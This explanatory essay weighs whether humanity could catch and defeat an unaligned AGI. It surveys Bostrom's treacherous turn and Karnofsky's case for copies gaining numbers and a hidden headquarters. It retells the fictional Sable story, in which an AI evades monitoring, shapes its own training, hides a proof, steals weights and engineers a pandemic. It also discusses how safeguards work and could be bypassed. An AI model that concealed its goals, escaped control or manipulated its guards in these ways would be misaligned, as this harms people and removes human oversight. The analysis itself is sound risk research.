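# Could an unaligned AGI be caught early and defeated in battle?

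## What it would mean to catch and defeat an unaligned AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. An AGI is unaligned, or misaligned, when its goals conflict with what its developers and users intend. Many writers on AI risk worry that such a system would attempt a takeover, meaning it would try to gain lasting power over humanity against humanity's will. A common reply is that even if a system did attempt this, people would notice early and defeat it by force. Whether that reply is right depends partly on what "early" and "defeat" can mean when the opponent is software.

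Most people's picture of such a fight comes from films. In the *Terminator* series, a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots, but the human resistance has nearly won when Skynet sends a killer back to 1984. In *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist's uploaded mind spreads across the internet until its enemies defeat it with a virus built from its own source code, though a mind able to improve itself would probably have changed that code by then. Humans lose in some stories, such as *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", in which robots kill most of humanity. But a long war with a human comeback makes a good plot, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), warns of a "good story bias" in how people imagine the future.

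Some scholars expect a real takeover attempt to succeed or fail quickly. An AGI with a clear advantage gains nothing from a long war in which people might cut its power, so it would do better to prepare in secret and win quickly. An AGI without that advantage could lose its servers within days of being exposed. A war of many years requires two sides that stay about equal, which is unlikely if one side is an AI system that is still improving.

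Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an extreme version of defeat in 2022, writing that losing to a powerful enough mind looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead "within the same second". AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, quotes the line and objects that both sides can lose a conflict. If everybody died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations, and the AI would probably doom itself too. This is a good objection for any AGI that still depends on human industry. Such a system would have to keep people working for a while or first acquire machines to replace them, and either would take time and leave traces. So the attack itself might be quick even if preparing for it took years.

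### An opponent that can be copied

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which developers produce through long and expensive training. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto chips and runs them. Each running instance is a copy, and the number of copies depends on compute, meaning the available chips and electricity. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running it is harder because the whole file has to sit in fast memory, which at that size usually requires a server full of specialised chips.

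An AGI could replace its losses much faster than an army, which needs about two decades to raise a new soldier. If people destroy 999 of an AGI's 1,000 copies, the remaining one has all the knowledge the others started with, and with enough chips it can soon be copied back to a thousand. Even destroying all thousand might not be enough, since the AGI can be restarted from a file on a disconnected drive. A copy could also be harder to find than an army, whose territory and supply lines are visible from the air, because it might be running in a rented data centre alongside a bank's accounting software. It might even be working for the defenders, who would probably use AI systems themselves and might not know which ones to trust.

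An AGI's dependence on hardware would be a disadvantage in a war, because it needs electricity and people can live and fight without it. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, imagines a rogue AI that is caught early in its plot and faces all the world's militaries while it still relies on people for power and servers. Titotal writes that it would then be "somewhat hard to outthink a missile". The argument is persuasive if the location of the AGI's servers is known, but weaker if it is not.

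### What counts as early

People could catch an unaligned AGI at several points in its life, and each gives them different tools.

During training, the weights sit on the developer's own machines. If engineers find hostile goals at this stage, they can stop the run, retrain the model or delete the weights, and nobody outside the company needs to know. After training, developers often use a new model internally before selling it. Copies of the model write code and run experiments, perhaps on the same systems that log their behaviour. The model is still easy to shut down at this point, but it has had chances to hide what it is doing.

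A rogue AI is a system that acts outside human control and against human intentions. If it has escaped by putting its weights on machines that its developer does not run, people have to find it before they can stop it. The latest point that could reasonably count as early is just after a first attack, when there is damage to investigate but the AGI has not yet gained the upper hand. People would then know that something is wrong, but they may not know that an AI is behind it.

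Catching an unaligned AGI early has to mean catching it below the winning threshold, the combination of ability and resources above which it would probably defeat all human opposition. The AGI's strength matters more than the stage at which it is caught. An AGI might in principle cross the threshold while still in internal use, if its developer had given it enough money, machinery and access. A clumsy one might still be far below it after attacking somebody. This definition is hard to apply because nobody knows where the threshold lies, and people in a crisis could not be sure whether the AGI had crossed it.

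### What counts as defeat

"Defeated" could mean that people have switched the AGI off, contained it, or destroyed every copy. Switching it off stops the running copies but leaves the weights on disk. Containing it leaves copies running, but only on machines that people control and from which the AGI cannot act on the outside world. Destroying every copy means erasing all the weights, including backups and stolen copies, and nobody could confirm that without knowing the contents of every drive on Earth.

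An achievable standard for defeating an unaligned AGI is to stop all copies that could still threaten people, by force or by cutting off the resources they run on. People could meet this standard even if a backup remained in a vault that only they could open, but not if a hidden copy still had a few chips to run on.

Shutting down an AI worldwide doesn't necessarily defeat it, as a war game in Washington illustrates. The post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes the game, which was based on the forecast *AI 2027* and whose players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI went conspicuously rogue, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for, and they shut it down internationally by unplugging all the servers. They still lost, because the lockdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding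 on a few computers "in the wild". At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power again. This is weak evidence about how a real crisis would go, since it rests on the players' judgement and on the game's assumption that the AI was far cleverer than they were.

Definitions of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, stop or contain an AI system, also differ on whether control can be regained. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. Under the stricter definition, a military victory would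 come close to implying that people had never lost control. The looser definition suits the present question better because it allows for people to regain control in battle.

Stix and colleagues propose their own scale, which grades loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). "Deviation" covers harm too small to reach the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps with heavy losses. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the standard example. A war that people win against an AGI would belong in the bounded class, so even victory could involve heavy losses.

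Defeating an unaligned AGI could do so much harm that few people would want to call it a success. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. Suppose governments stopped a rogue AGI by cutting power to several continents for months, and food distribution collapsed. The AGI would be defeated, but a great many people would have lost the ability to feed themselves.

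### Four cases

If a developer withdraws a model after it fails a safety test, the developer has caught a problem early, which is the least damaging outcome. The developer has not defeated the model in battle, because the model did not fight back. The failed test also does not establish that the model had hostile goals of its own, since a model can fail through error.

In the summer of 2026, agents in an OpenAI test hacked into another company's servers for days. If security staff stop an agent like that halfway through a break-in, they have caught it and defeated that one operation. They have defeated an AGI only if the agent was one and people also dealt with any other copies that could carry on. A warning shot is a failed or limited attack that shows people the danger while they can still act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds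 It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a warning shot would almost necessarily come from an AI much dumber than the superintelligence they fear, a mind far beyond the best human ones. If they are right, a record of stopping weak agents is poor evidence that people could stop strong ones.

People who talk about a battle with an unaligned AGI usually imagine finding it and using force on it, for example by having an air force bomb the data centre where it is running. The bombing defeats the AGI if every dangerous copy was in the building, but only delays it if one got out beforehand.

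A state that bombs a rival's AI project before anything has gone wrong has not caught and defeated an unaligned AGI, even if it uses the same aircraft against the same kind of building that an attack on one would. Its enemy is another government, and there may be no unaligned AGI to catch. Such a strike might prevent a dangerous system from being built, but it is an act of war between states, which is very different from defeating an AI that has already turned on people.

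### Five conditions for a victory

For people to catch an unaligned AGI and beat it, five things have to go right:

1. The AGI acts, or people expose it, while they can still beat it.
2. People notice it in time and identify what they are dealing with.
3. Those who have the means to stop it decide to use them before it is too late.
4. The means work, so that every copy that could still threaten people stops.
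5. The victory lasts, against both a surviving copy and the next AGI that somebody builds.

All five conditions have to hold, so the chance of a lasting victory is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅, where *p*₁ is the chance of the first condition, *p*₂ is the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each is 80 per cent, the chance of victory is about 33 per cent. If each is 95 per cent, it is about 77 per cent. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of the five probabilities. The same arithmetic applies to an AGI attempting a takeover, which must hide, gather resources and disarm its opponents, and can fail at any of these steps.

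Bostrom mainly doubts the first condition, because he expects an unaligned AI to behave well while it is weak and strike only once it can win, a pattern he calls the treacherous turn. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity has essentially lost once it faces a rogue superintelligence, and the sixth chapter of their book is titled "We'd Lose". By contrast, *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that faulty AIs would attack too soon and so give people warning, though titotal calls the argument speculation. Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that an AI could easily wipe out humanity, partly because the attempt might take long enough for people to respond.

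None of this applies to a takeover that happens without an attack. Chin and colleagues summarise work by Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from what people want because incentives favour relying on AI. They also describe Bales's distinction between domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people, incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, where they come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Domination involves an opponent that could be fought, but disenfranchisement could come about through legal contracts, elections and ordinary purchases, without ever giving an army a reason to act.

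## How strong an AGI would have to be to win

The winning threshold can be drawn as a line on a graph, with the AGI's ability on the horizontal axis and its resources on the vertical axis. Resources include compute, money, weapons, factories and people willing to help. For each level of ability, the line shows the minimum resources that would give the AGI a better than even chance of beating everyone who opposed it. The line slopes downwards because a more able AGI could win with fewer resources.

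People who disagree about whether humanity could win often disagree about two extreme cases. The first is a superintelligence that starts with very few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could still win, while Titotal thinks that below some amount of resources, no level of ability would be enough. The second is an AGI no cleverer than a capable person. One copy could not beat humanity, but a few hundred million copies might.

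### Chess with missing pieces

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity facing an AGI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He sees little point in working through the details of the game, because the amateur cannot expect to win. Titotal tested this comparison in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* by taking pieces away from the stronger player, a handicap known as odds.

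Elo ratings measure chess ability. A player rated *D* below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game, or about one point in eleven games if the gap is 400. Titotal is rated about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The opponent, the chess program Stockfish 14, had an estimated rating of 3549, about 700 above the best human player. By this formula, titotal would win about one even game in 1.3 million.

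| Stockfish plays without | Titotal's lead in material | Titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| a knight | 8% | lost every game |
| a rook | 14% | first draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| two bishops | 18% | won about half |
| a queen | 30% | won about 90% |

Titotal's method was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth nine points and a bishop or knight three, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 against 18, so the lead grows from 30 per cent to 50 per cent. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

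The result with the rook is surprising, since a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. Titotal explains that a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the lead. Similarly, in a war with an AGI, an army that takes months to mobilise, or has no target because nobody knows where the AGI is running, might contribute nothing before the outcome is settled.

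Titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can overcome. Miles's argument would imply that Stockfish could reliably beat an amateur with an extra queen, which it couldn't do. Titotal also suggests that people working with a weaker AI they control might beat a much cleverer rogue one.

The value of extra material also depends on the player's skill. Titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Governments have a great deal of resources but no experience of fighting an AGI, so it is hard to say which player they would resemble.

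### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish is a poor test of what a superior player can do with fewer pieces, because it looks for the best move against the best possible defence. Without a queen, every move loses to that defence, so its search does little to favour moves that would confuse a person. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 in odds games, where the engine starts with fewer pieces. Since then, volunteers connected with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have built versions of it for these games. Kolby Mcgowan, who works on their training, says in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025) that the team now generates more than 400,000 games for that training.

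More calculation alone did not produce the improvement. Joshi had an earlier version of Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent. It won 35 per cent of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25 per cent when it examined 20,000, because it played more like an ordinary engine the longer it searched.

Joshi's solution, called search-contempt, lets the engine search its own moves more thoroughly without assuming that the opponent does the same. The engine examines the opponent's possible replies in the usual way up to a fixed number of visits, then freezes the share of visits each reply has received. After that, it draws the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, including bad ones, while it continues to improve its own moves. With this method the engine won 58 per cent of games at 800 positions per move and 82 per cent at 20,000.

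The resulting style makes titotal's method hard to carry out. According to Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, Leela avoids exchanges even when this worsens its position, and steers games into pawn structures that people have rarely played. Kaufman, whose home computers run the odds engines, explains in the thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Leela avoids exchanges because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

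Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which strong players competed for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela replied at the speed of blitz chess, where a whole game takes a few minutes, and played up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card. It started 31 games without one of its rooks, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, another chess engine.

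In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

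People do much better against a handicapped chess engine when they have more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the difference between fast and slow games is about 600 rating points when its engine plays without a rook. It also estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would have an even match against the engine in slow chess with that handicap. If the same is true of a real conflict, the side with more resources but slower thinking should want it to last. People would need time to find out what the AGI was doing and to use their advantages.

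The Leela results weaken titotal's conclusion but don't overturn it. An extra queen was enough for an amateur to beat Stockfish, but the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* reports that players below FIDE master level (about 2300) generally cannot win a blitz match against Leela even at full queen odds. Titotal is rated about 1,200 points below that level. Enough material still beats a better player, as Xiong showed, but the amount required is far larger than the Stockfish games suggested.

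The Leela team introduced its queen-odds engine, which plays without its queen, to challenge lower-rated players, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By December 2025, about two years into the project, a person needed to be close to an international master to break even with it in blitz. People could similarly underestimate how large an advantage humanity would need over an AGI if they judge from an opponent that has not yet learned to fight from a weaker position. Much of Leela's improvement came from predicting human errors better, and an AGI trained on a large part of what people have written would have plenty of material from which to learn to do the same.

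### What chess leaves out

Titotal accepts that a conflict with an AGI would differ from chess in several ways that favour the more intelligent side. Chess players can both see the whole board, but in a conflict with an AGI each side would know some things that the other did not, and people might not know that the conflict had begun. An AGI could also bribe an official, blackmail an engineer or persuade a government that it was a useful ally, whereas chess pieces never change sides. Chess players also cannot invent new pieces halfway through a game.

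Chess players take turns, so the quicker thinker gets no extra moves. In a real conflict, an AGI that worked a hundred times faster than its opponents could take many actions before they had agreed on one. A reader replying to *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* points out that chess also has no real equivalent of acting outside the rules. A losing player who flipped the board over would just forfeit the game.

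Some of the differences between chess and war favour people. An extra queen is a lead of 30 per cent, but an AGI running on a few rented servers would face opponents with nearly all the world's money, weapons and land. The rules of chess also forbid outside help, while people fighting an AGI could use other AI systems, provided those systems were loyal. Chess is good evidence that ability and resources can substitute for each other up to a point, and that people's intuitions about where that point lies can be badly wrong. We can't work out from chess what the equivalent of a queen would be in a war.

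### Winning by numbers

In the chess games, one very able player faces a weak one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that even AI systems no more able than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes that they have human-like abilities and coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to.

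His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. He assumes that an AI system able to do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036. Drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he takes training to require 10^30 arithmetic operations and one copy to require 10^14 operations per second. The calculation is then:

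10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computation used to train the model would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training took six months, the same chips could run about 600 million copies at once. Karnofsky notes that several hundred million workers is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

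Copies that can do the work of well-paid engineers, scientists and traders could then earn money and use it to rent hardware for more copies. Some could also research how to run the model more efficiently, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He argues that humanity would then have a civilisation-level problem even if no single copy were smarter than a person.

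The estimate depends heavily on its two inputs, and both are guesses about a system that does not exist. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. That is still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces, so the argument holds even with fairly large errors in the estimate.

A bigger weakness is that workers are only useful if they have something to work with. There are too few laboratories for three hundred million AI researchers to each run an experiment, and a trading strategy earns less as more traders copy it. Copies of one model would probably also share blind spots. The AI population might therefore be much less effective than a human population of the same size, at least until it had its own machines to do physical work. But copies would not need to sleep, and developers could train a new skill once and give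 it to all of them.

The argument also assumes that the copies would cooperate against people. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky grants on Cold Takes that this is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks it fails if AI systems collectively have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. Titotal's hope that people could win with the help of a weaker AI depends on the opposite assumption. If most AI systems stayed loyal, the numbers in Karnofsky's calculation would favour humanity.

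### Money, helpers and a safe base

The copies would run on servers that people could switch off, so their numbers alone would not protect them. Karnofsky thinks a large AI population would look for a headquarters, meaning property where it could safely run servers, do research and eventually build military equipment. He describes several ways it could get one, but calls them speculative.

AI systems could set up a headquarters with the help of people they had deceived, blackmailed, or sincerely promised to treat well after a takeover. These helpers could rent servers and buy land in their own names, using money that the AI systems had earned or shown them how to earn. The headquarters would officially belong to people, so the authorities would have little reason to look at it. An AI system might not need a helper to rent its first servers, since cloud companies do not usually ask customers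 to appear in person.

AI systems could also use a headquarters that already exists. If a company runs millions of copies of an AI and has security flaws, the copies could falsify what its managers see, so that they appear to be working on the company's projects while working on their own. AI systems that already operated large numbers of drones could defend some territory themselves, or offer a government their services in return for protection.

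An AI headquarters would become harder to remove as it grew. Karnofsky compares it to a small country that larger countries hesitate to attack because it could do too much damage in return. Even if outsiders could tell that the systems there were gathering resources and behaving unethically, they might not know how serious the threat was.

Karnofsky thinks restricting AI to a small part of the world's computers would not remove the danger. Carl Shulman, a researcher he credits with some of the ideas, describes such a world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Much of the world's hardware would be unused, with little competition for it. A single escaped copy of an AI could break into a few servers, find a few helpers and pass for a group of people running a quantitative trading business.

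Each step is believable, since criminals already hide money, rent servers under false names and blackmail people. But criminals also get caught, often because an associate talks. Any of an AGI's helpers might inform on it, so using hundreds of them would be risky, though using very few would slow its growth. The plan is most convincing where the AI does ordinary business and its helpers do not know whom they work for, because they have nothing to report.

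### Killing everyone and taking over

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about. According to the summary of their findings in ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause extinction, and pandemics are the bigger threat.

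Killing everyone would be difficult mostly because people are so numerous and widely spread. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. People live on every continent and on remote islands, and they adapt. An AI trying to kill everyone would therefore have to follow the first disaster with further attacks, possibly over many years, in a world whose industry had collapsed.

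The RAND researchers identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control or have access to the physical systems that could cause it, persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain its hardware. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the researchers still considered AI capable of considerable devastation if it had the aim, enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

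Vermeer (2025) presents the result to a general audience in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, using a little mathematics to argue that wiping out humanity "wouldn't be that easy". This usefully corrects stories in which one released virus ends the species. But an AGI could win without killing everyone, since a takeover only requires lasting power over humanity.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would have no need to hurry once people had lost control. The AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons for an invented reason. The reply cites historical genocides as evidence that whoever already rules a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology.

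If this is right, the RAND researchers assessed extinction, which is harder to achieve than takeover. Killing the last survivors on remote islands is difficult, but an AGI would not need to reach them to control the world's governments, factories and armies. It might win by making credible threats and killing comparatively few people. Two of the four requirements would also be easier to meet, because an AGI that kept people alive could have them maintain its hardware and would not need to have extinction as its objective.

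The report is more relevant to the threshold because taking over also requires access to physical systems and a period of undetected preparation, and people can interfere with both. The RAND researchers count the time a physical attack takes in humanity's favour when the aim is extinction. That time could also help people resist an AGI that was trying to rule them, though it would help less if the AGI could disable their means of responding at the start.

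### Safeguards that would hold against any intelligence

People could also try to raise the threshold by making the world harder to attack. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A safeguard based on one of these limits should work against an opponent of any intelligence, and they propose that such safeguards could protect critical infrastructure.

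Encryption is the clearest example. A common kind of encryption key has 256 binary digits, which allows about 10^77 possible keys. A computer that tried 10^30 keys per second, far more than any existing computer can, would need about 10^39 years to try them all. Greater intelligence does not speed up the guessing, but it might reveal a flaw in the encryption method or in the software that uses it. Mathematicians have not proved that the common methods have no such flaws.

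Limits on communication also work regardless of how intelligent the opponent is. Copying a model with one terabyte of weights out of a building would take about three months over a connection that carried one megabit per second. Compressing the file could shorten this, and an AGI could do a lot of harm with much less data than its own weights. Still, the connection speed does limit copying, and engineers can calculate that limit in advance.

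People are the weakest part of most of these safeguards. An AI might trick an employee into revealing a key it cannot guess, or persuade someone to plug a device into an isolated computer. Human attackers have already reached isolated systems. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached machinery in an Iranian nuclear facility that had no connection to the internet, probably on a portable drive.

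Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose limiting an AI's ability to persuade its guards by requiring several people to act together before anyone can bypass a control. Persuasion can fail, so each additional person lowers the AI's chance of success. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one guard, and the guards' mistakes were independent, it would have a 0.1 per cent chance of fooling three guards and a one-in-a-million chance of fooling six.

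Independence is a strong assumption here. A forged order from a trusted commander might deceive all six guards for the same reason, and the chance of success would then stay close to 10 per cent. The AI might also get to try many times at many different sites. The idea is still sensible, because guards with different training, employers and sources of information would be harder to fool together. But the very small probabilities hold only if the guards' judgements are close to independent.

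Hardening helps no matter who built the attacker, which is a large advantage over making each AI system safe. Strong defences around power stations and laboratories would help against an unaligned AGI, a criminal using an obedient one, and a government trying to sabotage its rival. Even imperfect defences could make a takeover require more ability or preparation. They would help less against an AGI that invented a weapon nobody had planned for.

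The main practical objection is the amount of work. Defenders would have to protect electricity, water, food, hospitals, vehicles, weapons and the communications that connect them, then recheck the protections repeatedly as AI improved. Much of this equipment is old and belongs to organisations with small security budgets. Whether defenders could finish in time depends on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it (takeoff speed). A ten-year programme would be well worth starting if takeoff took twenty years, but if it took a few months, people would have to rely on whatever they had already built.

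## Whether an AGI would attack before it could win

Better defences help people win a battle only if it takes place while the AGI is still weak enough to lose. The main argument against relying on such a victory is that an AGI would have little reason to fight at that stage:

1. If an AGI is far below the winning threshold, people can switch it off without a battle.
2. If it is above the threshold, it would probably win.
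3. If it is in between, it can expect to get stronger, so it has reason to wait and to hide its goals.
4. A battle that people win therefore needs an AGI that is in this middle range and fights anyway.

An AGI above the threshold would, by definition, probably win. It is fairly clear that people could switch off a very weak one, though it might do damage first. The agents that broke into another company's servers in 2026 carried on for days, but stopping them did not require military force. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), limits his analysis to a similar "middle" range of ability between these extremes. He thinks that much weaker systems would pose little risk, and that theories of strategy would not apply to much stronger ones, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an ant-hill.

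The argument is most open to question in the middle range. It assumes that the AGI plans well ahead, expects to grow stronger and can conceal its goals for long enough. It also covers only what the AGI would choose to do, but people who expose an AGI in the middle range can attack it whether or not it is ready.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom describes the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (excerpted online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*). He imagines that driverless trucks and military drones have accidents for years, which investigators trace to errors of judgement. Smarter systems make fewer errors, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent, so they release it, and it turns on them.

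The researchers' evidence comes entirely from a period when the AI had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Suppose they initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is aligned, a 25 per cent chance that it is unaligned and impatient, and a 25 per cent chance that it is unaligned and patient. Only an impatient system would misbehave during the tests, so perfect results rule out only the kind of AGI that people would have caught anyway. The chance that the system is aligned rises to 67 per cent, but the chance that it is unaligned and patient also rises, from 25 to 33 per cent.

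Bostrom warns that an AI need not plan its betrayal from the start. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides this idea until nobody can stop it. Anyone who examined the AI's intentions before it had this idea would have found nothing hostile.

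An AI might also let people shut it down. Bostrom suggests that if it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals, it might deliberately malfunction in a way that gives them false confidence in the next design. People would then have caught and defeated one AI but made the next one more likely to succeed.

This thought experiment shows that waiting would be a good strategy for some unaligned systems, but not that training produces systems that can follow it or keep it up through months of testing.

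### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer version in the middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company named Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 specialised chips to work on mathematical problems. During the night, Sable develops a new way of thinking that Galvanic's monitoring systems cannot follow, and it realises that it could achieve more if it escaped.

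Galvanic plans to train Sable further on its answers the next day, so Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving problems to make the training strengthen them in all its later copies. It solves a few problems but leaves out the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the video channel AI in Context wrote to accompany its own version of the story, quotes the book's explanation that a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

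Galvanic then sells access to Sable. Copies inside large companies steal Sable's weights and get 2,000 chips on which one copy can run unwatched. Sable also breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with weights it designed itself. For two months, copies of Sable-mini earn money as remote freelancers, befriend lonely people and run scams. Over the next three months, Sable grows more worried about rival AIs. It sabotages several competitors, but some military laboratories use isolated networks that it cannot reach.

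Sable responds by designing a virus that causes a mild cold and, about a month later, twelve types of cancer. Each patient needs a personalised cure, which Sable-mini can work out by studying the patient's genome for an hour. Governments devote every available chip to running Sable-mini. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, robots replace the missing workers, and opposition to automation disappears. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely. It quickly becomes a superintelligence, and the last people die as its machines transform the planet.

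In this story, Sable attacks before it is invincible. It still needs people to run its data centres, but it acts partly because a rival might overtake it. Nobody fights back against Sable, because people never identify it as an enemy. They think they are fighting a disease, and they give Sable more computers to help. An AGI under pressure to move early could therefore choose an attack that people would mistake for an accident.

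The story also gives people many chances to discover Sable, including the theft of the weights, the hidden chips, the break-in at Galvanic and dozens of deceived helpers. If ten such operations each had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 65 per cent. According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares call the details illustrations and present only the ending as a prediction, comparing Sable to a chess engine that will certainly win, though nobody can foresee its moves. This is a reasonable reply about a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one for most of the story, and during those three years its success depends on the details.

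### How long the middle range would last

The longer an AGI stays in the middle range, the more chances people have to expose it and the more chances it has to make a mistake. Suppose its ability and resources could be combined into a single number, strength. If its strength doubles every *t* months and it leaves the middle range *k* times as strong as it entered, it spends *t* × log₂ *k* months there.

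If the middle range spans a factor of four in strength, an AGI would cross it in two doublings. That would take eight months if its strength doubled every four months, or two weeks if it doubled every week. A range spanning a factor of 100 would take about 27 months at the slower rate and less than seven weeks at the faster one. In these examples, the doubling time affects the duration more than the width of the range does. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured an AGI's strength or knows how wide the range is.

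Eight months might be enough for an investigation and an international shutdown, given that the lockdown in the Washington war game took a few months, but two weeks probably would not be. People could also strengthen their defences during that time. If those defences doubled in strength every year while the AGI doubled every four months, the AGI would gain on them by two doublings a year and would need a year to cross the range instead of eight months. Against an AGI that doubled every week, the same improvement in defences would give people only a few extra hours.

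The evidence on takeoff speed is mixed. Goldstein cites research on scaling laws, which found that language models' errors fall steadily and predictably as developers use more data and compute. This pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, and if an AGI's strength grew the same way, people could predict when it would reach the middle range. But he also cites experiments in which larger models could suddenly do tasks that smaller ones could not do at all.

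Sudden gains could make an AGI skip the middle range. If each new model were eight times as strong as the last, and the range spanned a factor of four, the chance that no model landed inside it would be roughly one in three. An AGI that landed below the range could still cross it gradually by acquiring more hardware, but if it landed above, people would never have a period when they could fight it and expect to win.

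AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, and Goldstein discusses the possibility that each improvement speeds up the next. If that happens, the pace of progress when people did most of the research would be a poor guide to later progress. Goldstein also points out that nobody knows how to convert a test score into a probability of winning a war.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the middle range could be very short. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on their book's website, they say they wanted to depict an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight from the overnight test to the superintelligence. They think real history often moves in such bursts, as when the world learned in August 1945 that an atomic bomb had destroyed a city.

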